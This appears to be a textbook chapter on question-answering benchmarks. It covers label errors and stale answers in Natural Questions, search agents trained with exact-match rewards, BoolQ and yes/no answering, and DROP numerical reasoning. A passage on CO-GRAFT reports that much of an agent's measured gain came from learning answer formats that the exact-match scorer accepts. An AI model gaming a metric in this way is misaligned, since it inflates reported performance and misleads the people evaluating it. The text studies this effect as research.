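Some reference answers are wrong. For 29.4% of the development questions, the crowdworkers' answers did not include the original one. In a sample of 50 of these questions, the most frequent reason was a harmless difference in wording, but in 26% the original answer was incorrect, which works out to about 8% of all development questions. For example, one question asks who was first inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The reference answer is John Fitch, the earliest-born member, but he entered in 2006, after Thomas Edison in 1973.

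Other answers are incomplete. *Progressively Pretrained Dense Corpus Index for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) gives the example "When did Brazil lose to in 2014 World Cup?", for which both Germany and the Netherlands are correct. In a check of 50 questions that two systems both missed, 14% of the errors were attributed to annotation problems like this and 16% to ambiguity.

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much all this lowers scores. They judged by hand what 12 systems had answered to 301 test questions:

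| | Exact match | Judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT, a language model that answered from memory, rose from near the bottom to first place once it had examples to follow. About half of the 493 correct answers that failed exact match were other wordings of a reference answer, which is a fault of the scoring method. The rest had more to do with the questions and their labels. A fifth of the 493 were answers to questions with open-ended lists of answers, 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960", and 14% came from ambiguous questions or wrong references. For example, the dataset gives the K'iche', a Maya people, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but Kamalloo and colleagues'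 annotators accepted "Mestizos".

Answers also go out of date. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) found that about 16.5% of the questions in the open version depend on when or where someone asks them. For example, the NBA's career leader in three-point shots was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. Even with an updated copy of Wikipedia, systems were about 15 points less accurate on questions whose answers had changed since the training data was collected than on those whose answers had not.

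In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a program to find current answers online and compared them with the reference answers in Natural Questions. As of 19 July 2025, 24.2% of the time-sensitive reference answers were out of date. The share of the whole dataset must be much smaller, because most questions are not time-sensitive. The 24.2% figure may be too high, because the program's answers matched the evidence it retrieved in only 89.5% of the cases that people checked.

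For seven of the eight language models in that study, 9.5% to 16.0% of responses to time-sensitive questions matched the current facts but not the reference answer. For the eighth, GPT-4o mini, the figure was 24.1%. That would mean it gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed, which is hard to believe of a small model without search. GPT-4o mini had also extracted the "current" answers from the web pages, so its responses may have matched its own output rather than the facts.

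### Training search agents

Researchers still use Natural Questions despite these faults. Jiang and colleagues counted more than 1,000 citations of it in 2024 alone. The open version is also used to train search agents, which are language models that write their own search queries and read the results before answering.

*Search-R1* (2025) trains a model by reinforcement learning on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The model tries each question many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, which requires an exact match with a reference answer. The model searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so most of the old answers are still valid. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 48.0% of the Natural Questions test correctly. A version without this training scored 34.9% when given search results for the question and 13.4% without search. *SOAR*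 (2026) and *Beyond Timestamps* (2026) followed *Search-R1* in using these two training sets and the same seven test sets.

When exact match is the reward, an agent that finds a correct answer missing from the references gets the same reward as one that invents an answer, so training discourages it from finding that answer again. In *A2Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) looked for such answers in 49,938 training questions, 15,000 of them from Natural Questions. They ran five search agents 16 times on each question, then used four language models to check whether the retrieved evidence supported any answer that differed from the reference. They found valid alternatives for 19.0% of the questions. They added these to the references and rewarded their own agent for finding as many reference answers as possible, while penalizing extra wrong ones.

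Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) show in *CO-GRAFT* that the reward also teaches answer formatting. They split an agent's work into reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and writing the final answer, then tested all 16 ways of dividing these jobs between a trained agent and its untrained version. For one model with 7 billion parameters, training raised the Natural Questions score from 25.5% to 48.2%. Writing the final answer accounted for 38% of this gain. With more lenient scoring, its share fell to −5%, so for this job the model had mostly learned to put its answers in the form that exact match accepts.

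Chandradevan and colleagues also fixed the number of searches instead of letting the trained agents decide. With a 3-billion-parameter model, one search per question did as well on Natural Questions as letting the agent choose, while HotpotQA needed two. Natural Questions is therefore a weak test of whether an agent knows when to keep searching.

Scores from this line of work have stayed near 50%. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) reports 47.2% on Natural Questions for a Search-R1 agent with 3 billion parameters and 49.6% for one with 30 billion. R2-D2, from 2021, scored 52.4% on the full test set. The comparison is loose because R2-D2 used 25 passages per question, while *Search-R1* normally supplies three per search. None of these agents is among the leading models of 2026. When people judged R2-D2's answers, its score on their sample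 rose by 18.6 points, so a good part of the gap between 50% and 100% comes from correct answers being marked wrong.

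## Yes/no questions

Natural Questions allows "yes" and "no" as short answers, but only about 1% of its questions have such an answer, so a system can ignore them with very little effect on its score. Yes/no questions need a different method from other questions because the passage rarely contains a "yes" or "no" for a span model to select. The system has to judge whether the evidence in the passage supports or contradicts the proposition in the question.

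### From question to proposition

"Was Jane born in France?" proposes that Jane was born in France. Checking a proposition against a text is natural language inference, also known as textual entailment. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2022), in *Yes, No or IDK*, match its three labels to three answers. One of their examples is the sentence "Jane, who is a native of Los Angeles, married a lawyer from NYC":

| Question | The sentence and the proposition | Answer |
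|---|---|---|
| Did Jane marry a lawyer? | Supports it | Yes |
| Was Jane born in France? | Contradicts it | No |
| Did Jane marry in NYC? | Neither | I don't know |

Answering the question about France takes several steps. A reader has to infer from "native" that Jane was born in Los Angeles, and has to know that Los Angeles is not in France and that nobody is born in two places. The sentence contains no negation and doesn't mention France. The question about the wedding can mislead a reader who relies on word matching, because "married" and "NYC" both occur in the sentence, but NYC is where the lawyer comes from.

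A yes/no question can have an answer even when a closely related span question has none. If a passage says Jane was born outside France, no span answers "Where in France was Jane born?", so a system trained on SQuAD 2.0 should abstain. But the answer to "Was Jane born in France?" is no.

### Adding yes and no to a span model

Developers can extend a span model to answer yes/no questions by adding the words "yes" and "no" to the input beside the passage, so that the start and end layers can select them like any other word. This is the simpler of two methods and needs no new parts, but the vector for "yes" has to reflect a judgement about the whole passage.

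The alternative is to add an extra output head, a small module that classifies the answer type. It converts the vector of the marker at the start of BERT's input into probabilities for "span", "yes" and "no", plus "no answer" if the dataset has unanswerable questions. When "span" is the most probable type, the start and end layers choose the answer as usual. The training loss for a yes/no question is only −log P(correct type), because there is no span to find.

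A head that predicts "yes" or "no" needs training examples, and Natural Questions has only about 3,000. CoQA, QuAC and HotpotQA also include yes/no questions, but CoQA and QuAC mainly test whether a model can follow a conversation, and HotpotQA mainly tests whether it can combine facts. In QuAC, 80% of the yes/no answers are "yes", so a head that had learned only to prefer "yes" would score fairly well.

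### BoolQ

*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) consists entirely of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. It uses the Natural Questions pipeline, including annotation, but keeps only searches that begin with one of 13 words, such as "did", "is" or "can".

The researchers discarded questions without a yes/no answer. For the rest, they kept only the passage the annotator had chosen, partly because different paragraphs of one page can give conflicting answers. These passages average about 108 tokens. This produced 13,000 questions, and the researchers added the 3,000 from Natural Questions. The combined set has 9,400 questions for training and 3,200 each for development and testing.

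Fewer than 40% of the questions in a sample only required recognizing a paraphrase:

| Inference | Share | Question | Evidence in the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38.7% | "Is Tim Brown in the Hall of Fame?" | Brown entered the Pro Football Hall of Fame in 2015 | Yes |
| Example or counterexample | 11.8% | "Are there any nuclear power plants in Michigan?" | Three plants supply about 30% of its electricity | Yes |
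| World knowledge | 8.5% | "Was designated survivor filmed in the White House?" | Filming takes place in Toronto | No |
| Implied by the wording | 8.5% | "Is static pressure the same as atmospheric pressure?" | Aircraft designers try to bring the two as close as possible | No |
| Missing mention | 6.6% | "Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team?" | She competed at the 2018 Olympic trials | No |
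| Other inference | 25.9% | "Is the sea snake the most venomous snake?" | The inland taipan has the most toxic venom | No |

Clark and colleagues suggest that people usually ask for simple facts directly, with "When was Obama born?" rather than "Was Obama born in 1962?", and use yes/no questions for more complicated requests. Negation is rare in the questions and passages, so a system has to infer most "no" answers from positive statements that rule the proposition out.

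Under strict entailment, the label for the question about Blair's daughter would be "neither", because nothing in the passage rules out that she made the team. The answer is "no" only because a passage about her skating would surely have included that fact.

### Why entailment data helped

Always answering "yes" gets 62.2% of the development questions right. Word-matching shortcuts worked well on SQuAD, but a linear classifier that used word overlap could not beat this baseline. BERT reached only 64.5% from the question alone and 66.7% from the passage alone.

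With both texts, a recurrent network got 69.6%. Clark and colleagues then trained the same network on a larger dataset first, before training it on BoolQ:

| Earlier training data | What the network learned to decide | Accuracy on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Whether a proposed answer is the right one or the plausible wrong one | 69.8% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Whether a sentence contains the answer | 71.4% |
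| Natural Questions | Which paragraph contains the answer | 72.8% |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, or neither | 73.2% |
| MNLI | The same, on more varied text | 75.6% |

Training on MNLI also raised BERT's test accuracy from 76.7% to 80.4%, the best result in the study. This surprised the researchers because SQuAD 2.0, which also pairs questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, is much more similar to BoolQ than MNLI's sentence pairs are.

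The BoolQ paper attributes the benefit of training on MNLI to the contradictions in that dataset. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy on the development questions from 82.2% to 78.4%, about what it scored without MNLI. In the recurrent network, however, removing either the contradictions or the supported pairs left accuracy at about 73%. Removing the "neither" pairs lowered accuracy by less than a point, although each removal took away about a third of the data.

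The useful part therefore seems to be the contrast between support and contradiction. Training on extractive questions teaches a system to find relevant text, but a passage is equally relevant whether the answer it supports is "yes" or "no". This conclusion depends somewhat on how the researchers converted the extractive datasets into classification tasks, and another conversion might have helped more.

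### What a forced choice hides

The best system's 80.4% is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and says "yes" to all the others. If "yes" is correct for 62.3% of those, as in the test set overall, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) × 0.623

A system that answered 48% of the questions correctly without guessing, and guessed the rest, could score 0.804 and match the best result in the study. Nobody could tell from the score which answers were guesses.

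A one-word answer also gives a user nothing to check. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021) used one model to mark a piece of text as evidence and a second to read the surrounding passage and answer yes or no. They trained both models on TyDi QA, a multilingual dataset in which about a tenth of the questions are yes/no, and tested them on BoolQ.

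The second model scored 74.3 F1 on the yes/no labels, compared with 63.0 for always answering "yes". But three people who examined the evidence for 77 of the questions judged only 58% of it relevant and another 26% weakly relevant, so some correct answers probably came with poor evidence. Giving the second model BoolQ's own passage raised its score to 78.9, so finding the right text was part of the difficulty. Contrast sets for BoolQ provide another check by changing questions slightly so that their answers flip.

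### Adding "I don't know"

Sulem and colleagues added a third answer to BoolQ for questions that the passage doesn't answer. To create these questions, they randomly selected half of the "yes" questions and half of the "no" questions and paired each with a different BoolQ passage, the one that shared the most nouns or verbs with the question. For instance, they paired "Do they make a new Lombardi Trophy every year?" with a passage that covers who receives the trophy but not how often a new one is made.

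The new pairs make up a third of the enlarged dataset. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 development pairs and agreed that 95 were unanswerable. One judged that the question and passage were on unrelated topics in 43% of the pairs, and the other put the figure at 63%. A system could reject such pairs without reading closely. One combined a question about the seventh season of a television series with a passage about a football club's seasons.

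The researchers trained BERT on the original and the enlarged dataset, with and without earlier training on other data:

| Earlier training data | Accuracy, two answers | Accuracy, three answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 33.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 62.1% | 35.3% |
| MNLI | 78.2% | 42.7% |
| MNLI, reduced to "contradicts" or "does not" | 79.5% | 43.3% |

Sulem and colleagues conclude that adding "I don't know" as a third answer makes the task considerably harder. But these scores are suspiciously low. Always answering "yes" would be right for 41.4% of the enlarged development set, which is higher than two of the four systems' scores and close to the other two. Always answering "I don't know" would score 33.3%, almost the same as BERT without earlier training.

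The same thing happened on a second test of 999 simple questions about events, 52% of which have "I don't know" as the answer. BERT scored 52.02% both without earlier training and after ordinary MNLI training. It may have been answering "I don't know" nearly every time, in which case the scores reflect a failure of training more than the difficulty of the task.

Training on the enlarged dataset does seem to help. When the researchers trained BERT on it before SQuAD 2.0, the model abstained on 42.4% of the unanswerable event questions with a tempting answer from their 2021 study, up from 20.8%. This was almost as high as the rate with MNLI training.

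More recent models can use a third answer besides yes and no well when the task calls for one. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 two sets of logic problems with the answers "true", "false" and "uncertain". Both models got 85% to 87% right on one set, FOLIO. Across both sets, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct.

Giving a model the option to say it doesn't know may not be enough. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable multiple-choice medical questions correctly, but chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was the correct choice. Nobody had warned the model that some questions were unanswerable. In an earlier study of the same questions, such warnings raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7% to around 50%.

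### Leaning towards yes or no

A system that is unsure may favour "yes" or "no". People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five language models for this bias by rewording questions about legal texts. The neutral form offered two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void". Other forms asked whether a clause is valid, or whether the model agrees or disagrees that it is.

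On 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the first label 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. The other forms should have produced matching numbers of "no" answers:

| Form of the question | "No" answers expected | "No" answers given |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this clause valid?" | 1,265 | 2,145 |
| "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | 1,265 | 1,977 |
| "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | 2,129 | 1,476 |

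Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", whatever it means in context. But for the "disagree" form, Braun compares GPT-4o's 1,476 "no" answers with its 1,265 choices of the second label. A "no" to that question means the first label, so the right comparison is with the 2,129 choices of that label, and GPT-4o answered "no" too rarely. So did the other four models. The English results fit better with a tendency to reject the statement in the question, which is roughly the opposite of the human tendency. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

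The tendency did not always make answers worse. GPT-4o made 48% more correct rejections and 29% more mistaken ones with the plain yes/no form than with the neutral form.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", including recent models trained to reason. Developers can often correct for this by measuring the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" when the input has no content, then dividing its probabilities on real questions by those values.

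A model that leans towards "yes" scores higher on BoolQ than one that leans equally towards "no", because 62% of the answers are "yes". A model that gets 95% of the "yes" questions and 60% of the "no" questions right has an accuracy of 0.62 × 95 + 0.38 × 60 = 81.7%. With the two rates swapped, its accuracy would be 73.3%. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions would show which way a model leans.

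### Label errors and recent scores

The 90% usually given as human performance on BoolQ measures the quality of its labels. Three of the BoolQ researchers agreed on answers to 110 questions, and the original annotators' answers matched 99 of them. Of the 11 mismatches, six were debatable and five were misreadings by the annotators. If the researchers were right, a perfect reader scored against the original labels would get between 90% and 95.5% on that sample, depending on how many of the debatable questions they answered as the annotators did.

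Declerck and colleagues later found similar problems. For example, the question "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is labelled "yes", although its passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. They also object to the label "yes" on a question about whether a redback spider's bite can kill. That label is easier to defend, because the passage reports no deaths since an antivenom became available in 1956, which suggests there were deaths before then.

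Rosenthal and colleagues had annotators answer 2,378 BoolQ questions again. All five annotators saw 247 of these questions, and the majority reversed the original answer on 16 of them. Across the full set, the annotators marked 13% as unanswerable, including "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?", because the passage they saw never mentions Australia. Some questions have two correct answers. The answer to "Do you need to say check in chess?" depends on the game, because players customarily announce "check" in informal games but rarely in formal competitions. Not every disagreement is an error in BoolQ, since these annotators saw more text than BoolQ provides, sometimes from a different version of the page.

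BoolQ is one of the ten tasks in *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests. The five systems with the best overall SuperGLUE results in 2023 scored 90.5% to 92.4% on BoolQ, compared with 89.0% for humans. The human score is based on only 100 questions, each decided by a majority vote of five crowdworkers. Its 95% margin of error is therefore about six points either way, so the systems' lead could be due to chance.

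Language models without special training have scored somewhat lower. ChatGPT got 86.8% in 2023. The highest result on Wizwand's *Boolean Question Answering on BoolQ (Accuracy)*, a page that collects scores, is 88.9% for a Qwen 3 model in May 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 are more capable than Qwen 3, but the labels leave little room for much higher scores.

Whether BoolQ can still separate good systems depends partly on how the differences between their scores compare with statistical error. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation as exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth systems divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the top systems are indistinguishable. The formula gives 0.88 for the five SuperGLUE systems, which Akhtar and colleagues would class as high saturation.

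However, their standard error uses the square root of the number of test questions in place of the number itself, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis. With the actual number, about 3,200, the 1.9-point gap is 2.7 standard errors and the index falls below 0.001, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of it may come from predicting the annotators' mistakes.

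## Numerical reasoning and the DROP benchmark

The answer to a question can be a number that the passage doesn't state but that can be worked out from it, such as Victoria's total number of seats in the federal parliament. Answering such a question takes discrete reasoning, which means adding, subtracting, counting, sorting or comparing information from the passage. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the main benchmark for this skill, DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs).

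### Easy sums, scattered facts

Arithmetic word problems also require calculation, but the solver doesn't have to search for the facts. In a typical example from *Giving BERT a Calculator* (Andor, He and colleagues, 2019), a box holds 7 bottle caps, Linda puts in 7 more, and the solver has to say how many there are now. The problem is one sentence long, and every number in it matters. Harder collections mostly add mathematics, not reading. MathQA problems, for example, average 38 words and five operations, and some take more than 30 operations.

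A DROP passage averages about 200 words and typically contains 10 to 20 numbers, most of them irrelevant to any one question. One passage describes an American football game in which Matt Prater kicks a 43-yard field goal for Denver, and John Kasay kicks field goals of 39, 44 and 42 yards for Carolina. The question is "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" Comparing three with one is easy, but a reader must first find the four field goals in different parts of the passage, credit each to the right kicker and ignore the distances. The correct answer is John Kasay, but BiDAF, the neural span model from 2016, answered "Matt Prater".

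Dua and colleagues examined 350 questions and found that to answer one, a reader needs an average of 2.18 separate stretches of the passage, about 26 words apart. A fifth of the questions need at least three. They modelled the questions on those people had written about tables, and chose simple operations to force a system to analyse the whole paragraph. Most of the difficulty would be gone if each passage had already been turned into an accurate table.

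### Building the dataset

The researchers looked for Wikipedia passages that describe a series of events and contain many numbers. Summaries of National Football League games and history articles worked well, and the researchers added other passages with at least 20 numbers. Crowdworkers saw five random passages at a time and wrote a total of at least 12 questions about any of them. Each batch paid $5.

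BiDAF tried to answer each question in the background as the worker typed it, and the worker could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong. An answer could be one or more spans from the passage or the question, a date, or a number. Questions with numerical answers had to name a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?", so that the answer could be just a number.

The workers wrote 96,567 questions on about 6,700 passages, at a total cost of $60,000. The researchers put 77,409 questions in the training set, 9,536 in the development set and 9,622 in the test set, keeping all questions about one passage together. Other workers then gave at least two more answers to each development and test question. They agreed more often on numbers than on spans, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for numbers and 0.62 for spans, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

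The 350 questions that the researchers sorted by hand show what kinds of reasoning DROP requires. The shares add up to 126% because some questions need more than one kind:

| Reasoning | Share | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How far a painting's price exceeded its estimate | 4300000 |
| Selection | 19.4% | Which of two named men was the professor who helped produce a play | Don Mueller |
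| Comparison | 18.2% | Whether Charles travelled first to Castile (1517) or Barcelona (1518) | Castile |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals | John Kasay |
| Addition | 11.7% | The date of an event "the next day" after 2 March 1992 | 3 March 1992 |
| Sorting | 11.7% | The kicker question again, which needs both | John Kasay |
| Several spans | 6.0% | The three places where people were killed | Kavadarci, Negotino, Vatasha |
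| Working out who is who | 3.7% | How long after his marriage James Douglas succeeded his father-in-law | 10 |
| Other arithmetic | 3.2% | How many of 60,000 adherents were left after a 75% fall | 15000 |
| Other | 6.8% | What an abbreviation stands for | Annual Financial Report |

Selection questions are close to what SQuAD already tested, but comparison questions such as the Castile one require a further step. The passage mentions both journeys in order but doesn't describe either as the first, so the reader has to compare their dates. BiDAF answered "Aragon" instead of "Castile".

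BiDAF's low scores on these questions prove little, because the workers discarded any question it could answer. Filtering with BiDAF may also have removed ordinary questions that a good reading test would keep. But the filter cannot fully explain the low scores of other systems, because they played no part in choosing the questions.

### First results

| System | F1 on test questions |
|---|---|
| QANet, question only | 8.6 |
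| Best system that converts the passage to a table | 11.5 |
| BiDAF | 27.5 |
| QANet | 28.4 |
| BERT | 32.7 |
| NAQANet | 47.0 |
| Humans | 96.4 |

BERT's exact match on SQuAD 1.1 was 84.7 in the same study, far higher than on DROP. The researchers answered 560 test questions themselves to produce the human score, so it is less likely than SQuAD's to be too low. An answer with the wrong number gets an F1 of zero on DROP.

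BERT could not have scored anywhere near 96, because 45% of the training questions have answers that are not spans of the passage. Assuming a similar share in the test set, a perfect span model would get about 55. The breakdown by answer type, from the development questions, shows where the two systems differ:

| Answer type | Share | BERT F1 | NAQANet F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 61.9% | 14.8 | 44.2 |
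| One span | 31.7% | 70.1 | 64.6 |
| Several spans | 4.8% | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Date | 1.6% | 42.8 | 35.5 |

BERT did better than NAQANet on every answer type except numbers, which make up most of the dataset. It scored 14.8 on numerical answers by extracting numbers that happened to appear in the passage. NAQANet, which Dua and colleagues built on QANet, had a weaker encoder but could produce numbers that weren't in the passage. Combining BERT's scores on the other three types with NAQANet's score on numbers would give 0.619 × 44.2 + 0.317 × 70.1 + 0.048 × 25.0 + 0.016 × 42.8, or about 51.5, so a better encoder for spans alone would not have helped much.

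The systems that convert the passage to a table and then query it did worst because the conversion lost too much information. In a sample of 60 questions, only a quarter of the tables contained the information needed for the answer.

### How NAQANet produces a number

NAQANet has four output heads, one for each way of producing an answer:

- The first picks a span of the passage, like an ordinary span model.
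- The second picks a span of the question, which helps with questions like "Castile or Barcelona?"
- The third chooses a count from 0 to 9.
- The fourth gives every number in the passage a plus, a minus or a zero, and adds up the result.

A classifier first chooses among the four, as in the systems for yes/no questions.

The painting question shows how the arithmetic head is supposed to work. According to the passage, *Untitled (1981)* sold for $16.3 million, "well above its $12 million high estimate". The question asks how many more dollars that was. BiDAF answered "$16.3 million", so it found a relevant amount but did not subtract. Suppose the arithmetic head assigns these invented probabilities:

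| Number | Plus | Minus | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 16,300,000 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 12,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The most probable signs give 16,300,000 − 12,000,000 = 4,300,000, and their joint probability is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684. The network only predicts the signs, and ordinary software does the subtraction, so the calculation is always correct if the signs are right.

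Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019) point out in *NumNet* that NAQANet handled only whole numbers, so the real system would have had trouble with this question, which involves 16.3. When they rebuilt the system, removing support for decimals cut its development F1 from 64.5 to 51.2. A good part of NAQANet's low score was therefore unrelated to reasoning.

In another passage, 25 of a commander's 150 men were sick, and the question was how many were not. NAQANet can express 150 − 25 = 125, but it answered 145. The passage spells 25 as "Twenty-five", and 145 is 150 − 5, so the software that finds numbers may have read only "five". When asked what year a 15-year war that began in 1683 ended, NAQANet picked the right numbers but subtracted 15 instead of adding it, and answered 1668.

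The head also predicts each number's sign separately, which can produce nonsensical answers. One passage lists 55,893 Chinese and 48,341 European residents of Bangkok, and the question is how many more Chinese there are. Andor and colleagues found that NAQANet assigned a minus to the first number and a zero to all the others, so its answer was −55,893.

The count head has a different weakness, which is that it never lists the things it counts. It is a ten-way classifier applied to a summary of the passage. For a question about how many ethnic groups in Skopje had fewer than 10,000 people, it predicted 2, but the passage gives three: Turks, Bosniaks and Vlachs. The output doesn't show which group it missed, or whether it predicted 2 only because that is a common count.

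The model cannot produce some answers. The passage about the 60,000 adherents says that their number fell by "some 75%". Finding the 15,000 who remained means multiplying 60,000 by 25%. With only plus, minus and zero, the model can combine the two numbers into 60,075 or 59,925 but never 15,000. It also cannot give a count of 12, or the share of a population that is *not* American unless the passage contains the number 100 to subtract from. Questions that need a count and then a subtraction fail because the heads cannot pass results to each other.

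The arithmetic head was the most useful addition to QANet. On its own, it raised test F1 from 28.4 to 43.0, while the count head alone raised it to 32.8. Letting the system pick spans from the question made no difference by itself.

### Learning from the answer alone

DROP records the answer to a numerical question, but not the calculation that produces it. A program therefore has to search for every calculation that gives the right answer before training can start. A passage with 20 numbers allows 3²⁰ calculations, about 3.5 billion, because each number can be added, subtracted or left out. Dua and colleagues therefore searched only sums and differences of two numbers. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs, each with one sum and two differences, which makes 570 candidates.

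Several of these may give the right number for the wrong reason. Min, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, use a question about how much longer Rob Bironas's longest field goal was than John Carney's only one. The answer is 4, and the search finds at least three ways to get it:

- 40 − 36, Bironas's longest field goal minus Carney's
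- 41 − 37, a touchdown pass minus one of Bironas's shorter field goals
- 10 − 6, another touchdown pass minus a number from the team's record of wins and losses

Only the first is correct. The number questions in DROP have a mean of 8.2 such calculations and a median of 3. NAQANet can also produce 4 with its count head, which adds another incorrect way to get every small answer.

NAQANet's training adds up the probabilities of all the derivations that reach the right answer and penalizes the system by

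−log Σ P(derivation)

Suppose that early in training the system gives 40 − 36 a probability of 0.05, 41 − 37 a probability of 0.30 and 10 − 6 a probability of 0.05. The sum is 0.40 and the penalty is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. The penalty could fall to zero if 41 − 37, the wrong calculation, got a probability of 1. Each update also strengthens the derivations in proportion to their current probabilities, so 41 − 37 receives 0.30 / 0.40, or three quarters, of the total strengthening.

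The training score is the same whether the model learns the right calculation or one that gives the right answer by accident. But on another passage, subtracting the length of a field goal from that of a touchdown pass can give a number unrelated to the question. The method probably avoids complete failure because the accidental matches differ from one question to the next, while "longest minus only" works whenever a question asks for it.

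Min and colleagues changed one thing. At each step, their system picks the single derivation that it currently considers most probable and trains on that as if it were the recorded solution. They tested this on the development questions with number answers:

| Training method | Exact match, BERT | Exact match, QANet |
|---|---|---|
| First derivation on the list | 42.9 | 36.1 |
| Sum over all derivations | 39.7 | 43.8 |
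| Most probable derivation | 52.8 | 45.0 |

The gain over the sum was 13.1 points with BERT and only 1.2 with QANet. The two systems had different sets of operations, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the benefit depends a lot on the model. For the field goal question, the system ranked 10 − 6 first after 1,000 training steps and 40 − 36 first after 2,000. In a sample of 50 development questions, 92% of its correct answers came from a correct calculation.

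Andor and colleagues found two or more derivations for 36% of the answers they could derive. At the start of training, their model spread its probability over about six alternatives. After four passes through the data, it typically gave one of them 95% to 99%. They describe this as resolving the ambiguity, but it shows only that the model settled on one derivation, which may not be the correct one.

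The wording of the question can also help in choosing a solution. In *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) trained a second model to reconstruct the question from a proposed solution. It should be easier to guess from 40 − 36 than from 10 − 6 that the question was about two men's field goals. The main system then trains on the solution that best predicts the question. This method scored 70.3 F1 on DROP's number questions, compared with 68.7 for the method of Min and colleagues and 55.6 for the sum. Most of the improvement over the sum therefore comes from choosing one derivation, rather than from this better way of choosing it.

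*Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) describes a system that uses even less guidance. It learns by reinforcement, with an exact match on the answer as its only reward. Another option is to pay people to write down the calculations. *A Neural-Symbolic Approach to Natural Language Understanding* (2022) did this for 32,011 of the training questions but found it too expensive for the rest.

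### A larger set of operations

Andor and colleagues kept NAQANet's division of labour but replaced its sign assignment. Their system, built on a large BERT model, scores whole operations together with their arguments. For the Bangkok question it can choose Diff(55893, 48341), and a calculator returns 7,552. Because a difference always has two arguments in this system, it cannot put a minus sign on one number and leave out the other.

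The researchers added the operations one at a time:

| Operations available | F1 on development questions |
|---|---|
| Spans, counts, sums and differences of two numbers | 69.9 |
| Also 100 minus a number | 78.8 |
| Also sums of three numbers | 80.1 |
| Also pairs of spans | 80.5 |

Adding the ability to subtract a number from 100 was enough to raise a system's score on DROP by almost nine points. Many DROP passages contain census percentages, and the crowd workers who wrote the questions often asked what share of people did *not* belong to some group. The operation is legitimate, but a system that gains nine points from it has been fitted to this dataset and might gain nothing from it on passages about chemistry or shipping.

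With extra training on the conversational dataset CoQA, the system reached 80.5 F1 on the test questions, and an ensemble of six reached 81.8. The design allows multiplication, but the researchers left it out for DROP because they considered it absent from the data, although the question about the 60,000 adherents needs it. When they added multiplication and division for a set of 562 arithmetic word problems, the model learned to use them from that small set. Training on DROP as well raised its accuracy on the word problems from 74.0% to 83.2%, so the two kinds of problem have something in common.

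### Graphs over numbers

Ran and colleagues thought the problem started earlier in the model, in the encoder, which treats 49 and 47 like any other words. They asked their rebuilt version of NAQANet whether a city had more people under 18 (10.1%) or between 18 and 24 (56.2%). It answered "under the age of 18", and gave the same answer when they asked which group was smaller.

NumNet builds the order of the numbers into the model. Each number in the passage or question becomes a node in a graph. An arrow of one type connects a number to every smaller one, and an arrow of another type marks the reverse relation, including equality. The model then updates the vector for each number in three steps:

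1. It estimates how relevant each number is to the question.
2. Each number receives information from the numbers it is connected to, weighted by relevance and processed according to the type of arrow.
3. The model combines this with the number's own vector.

In NumNet, one round of message passing adds information to each number's representation about which numbers are directly larger or smaller. Sorting requires several rounds, and NumNet normally uses three. It has the same output heads as NAQANet.

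NumNet scored 68.0 F1 on the test questions, 21 points above the original NAQANet. Most of the gain came from rebuilding NAQANet with decimals, the number 100 and a few other repairs, which raised its score to 64.3. NumNet's graph accounts for the remaining 3.7 points. In a more direct test on the development questions, keeping the graph's nodes but removing the information about which number is larger lowered F1 by a similar amount, from 68.0 to 65.2.

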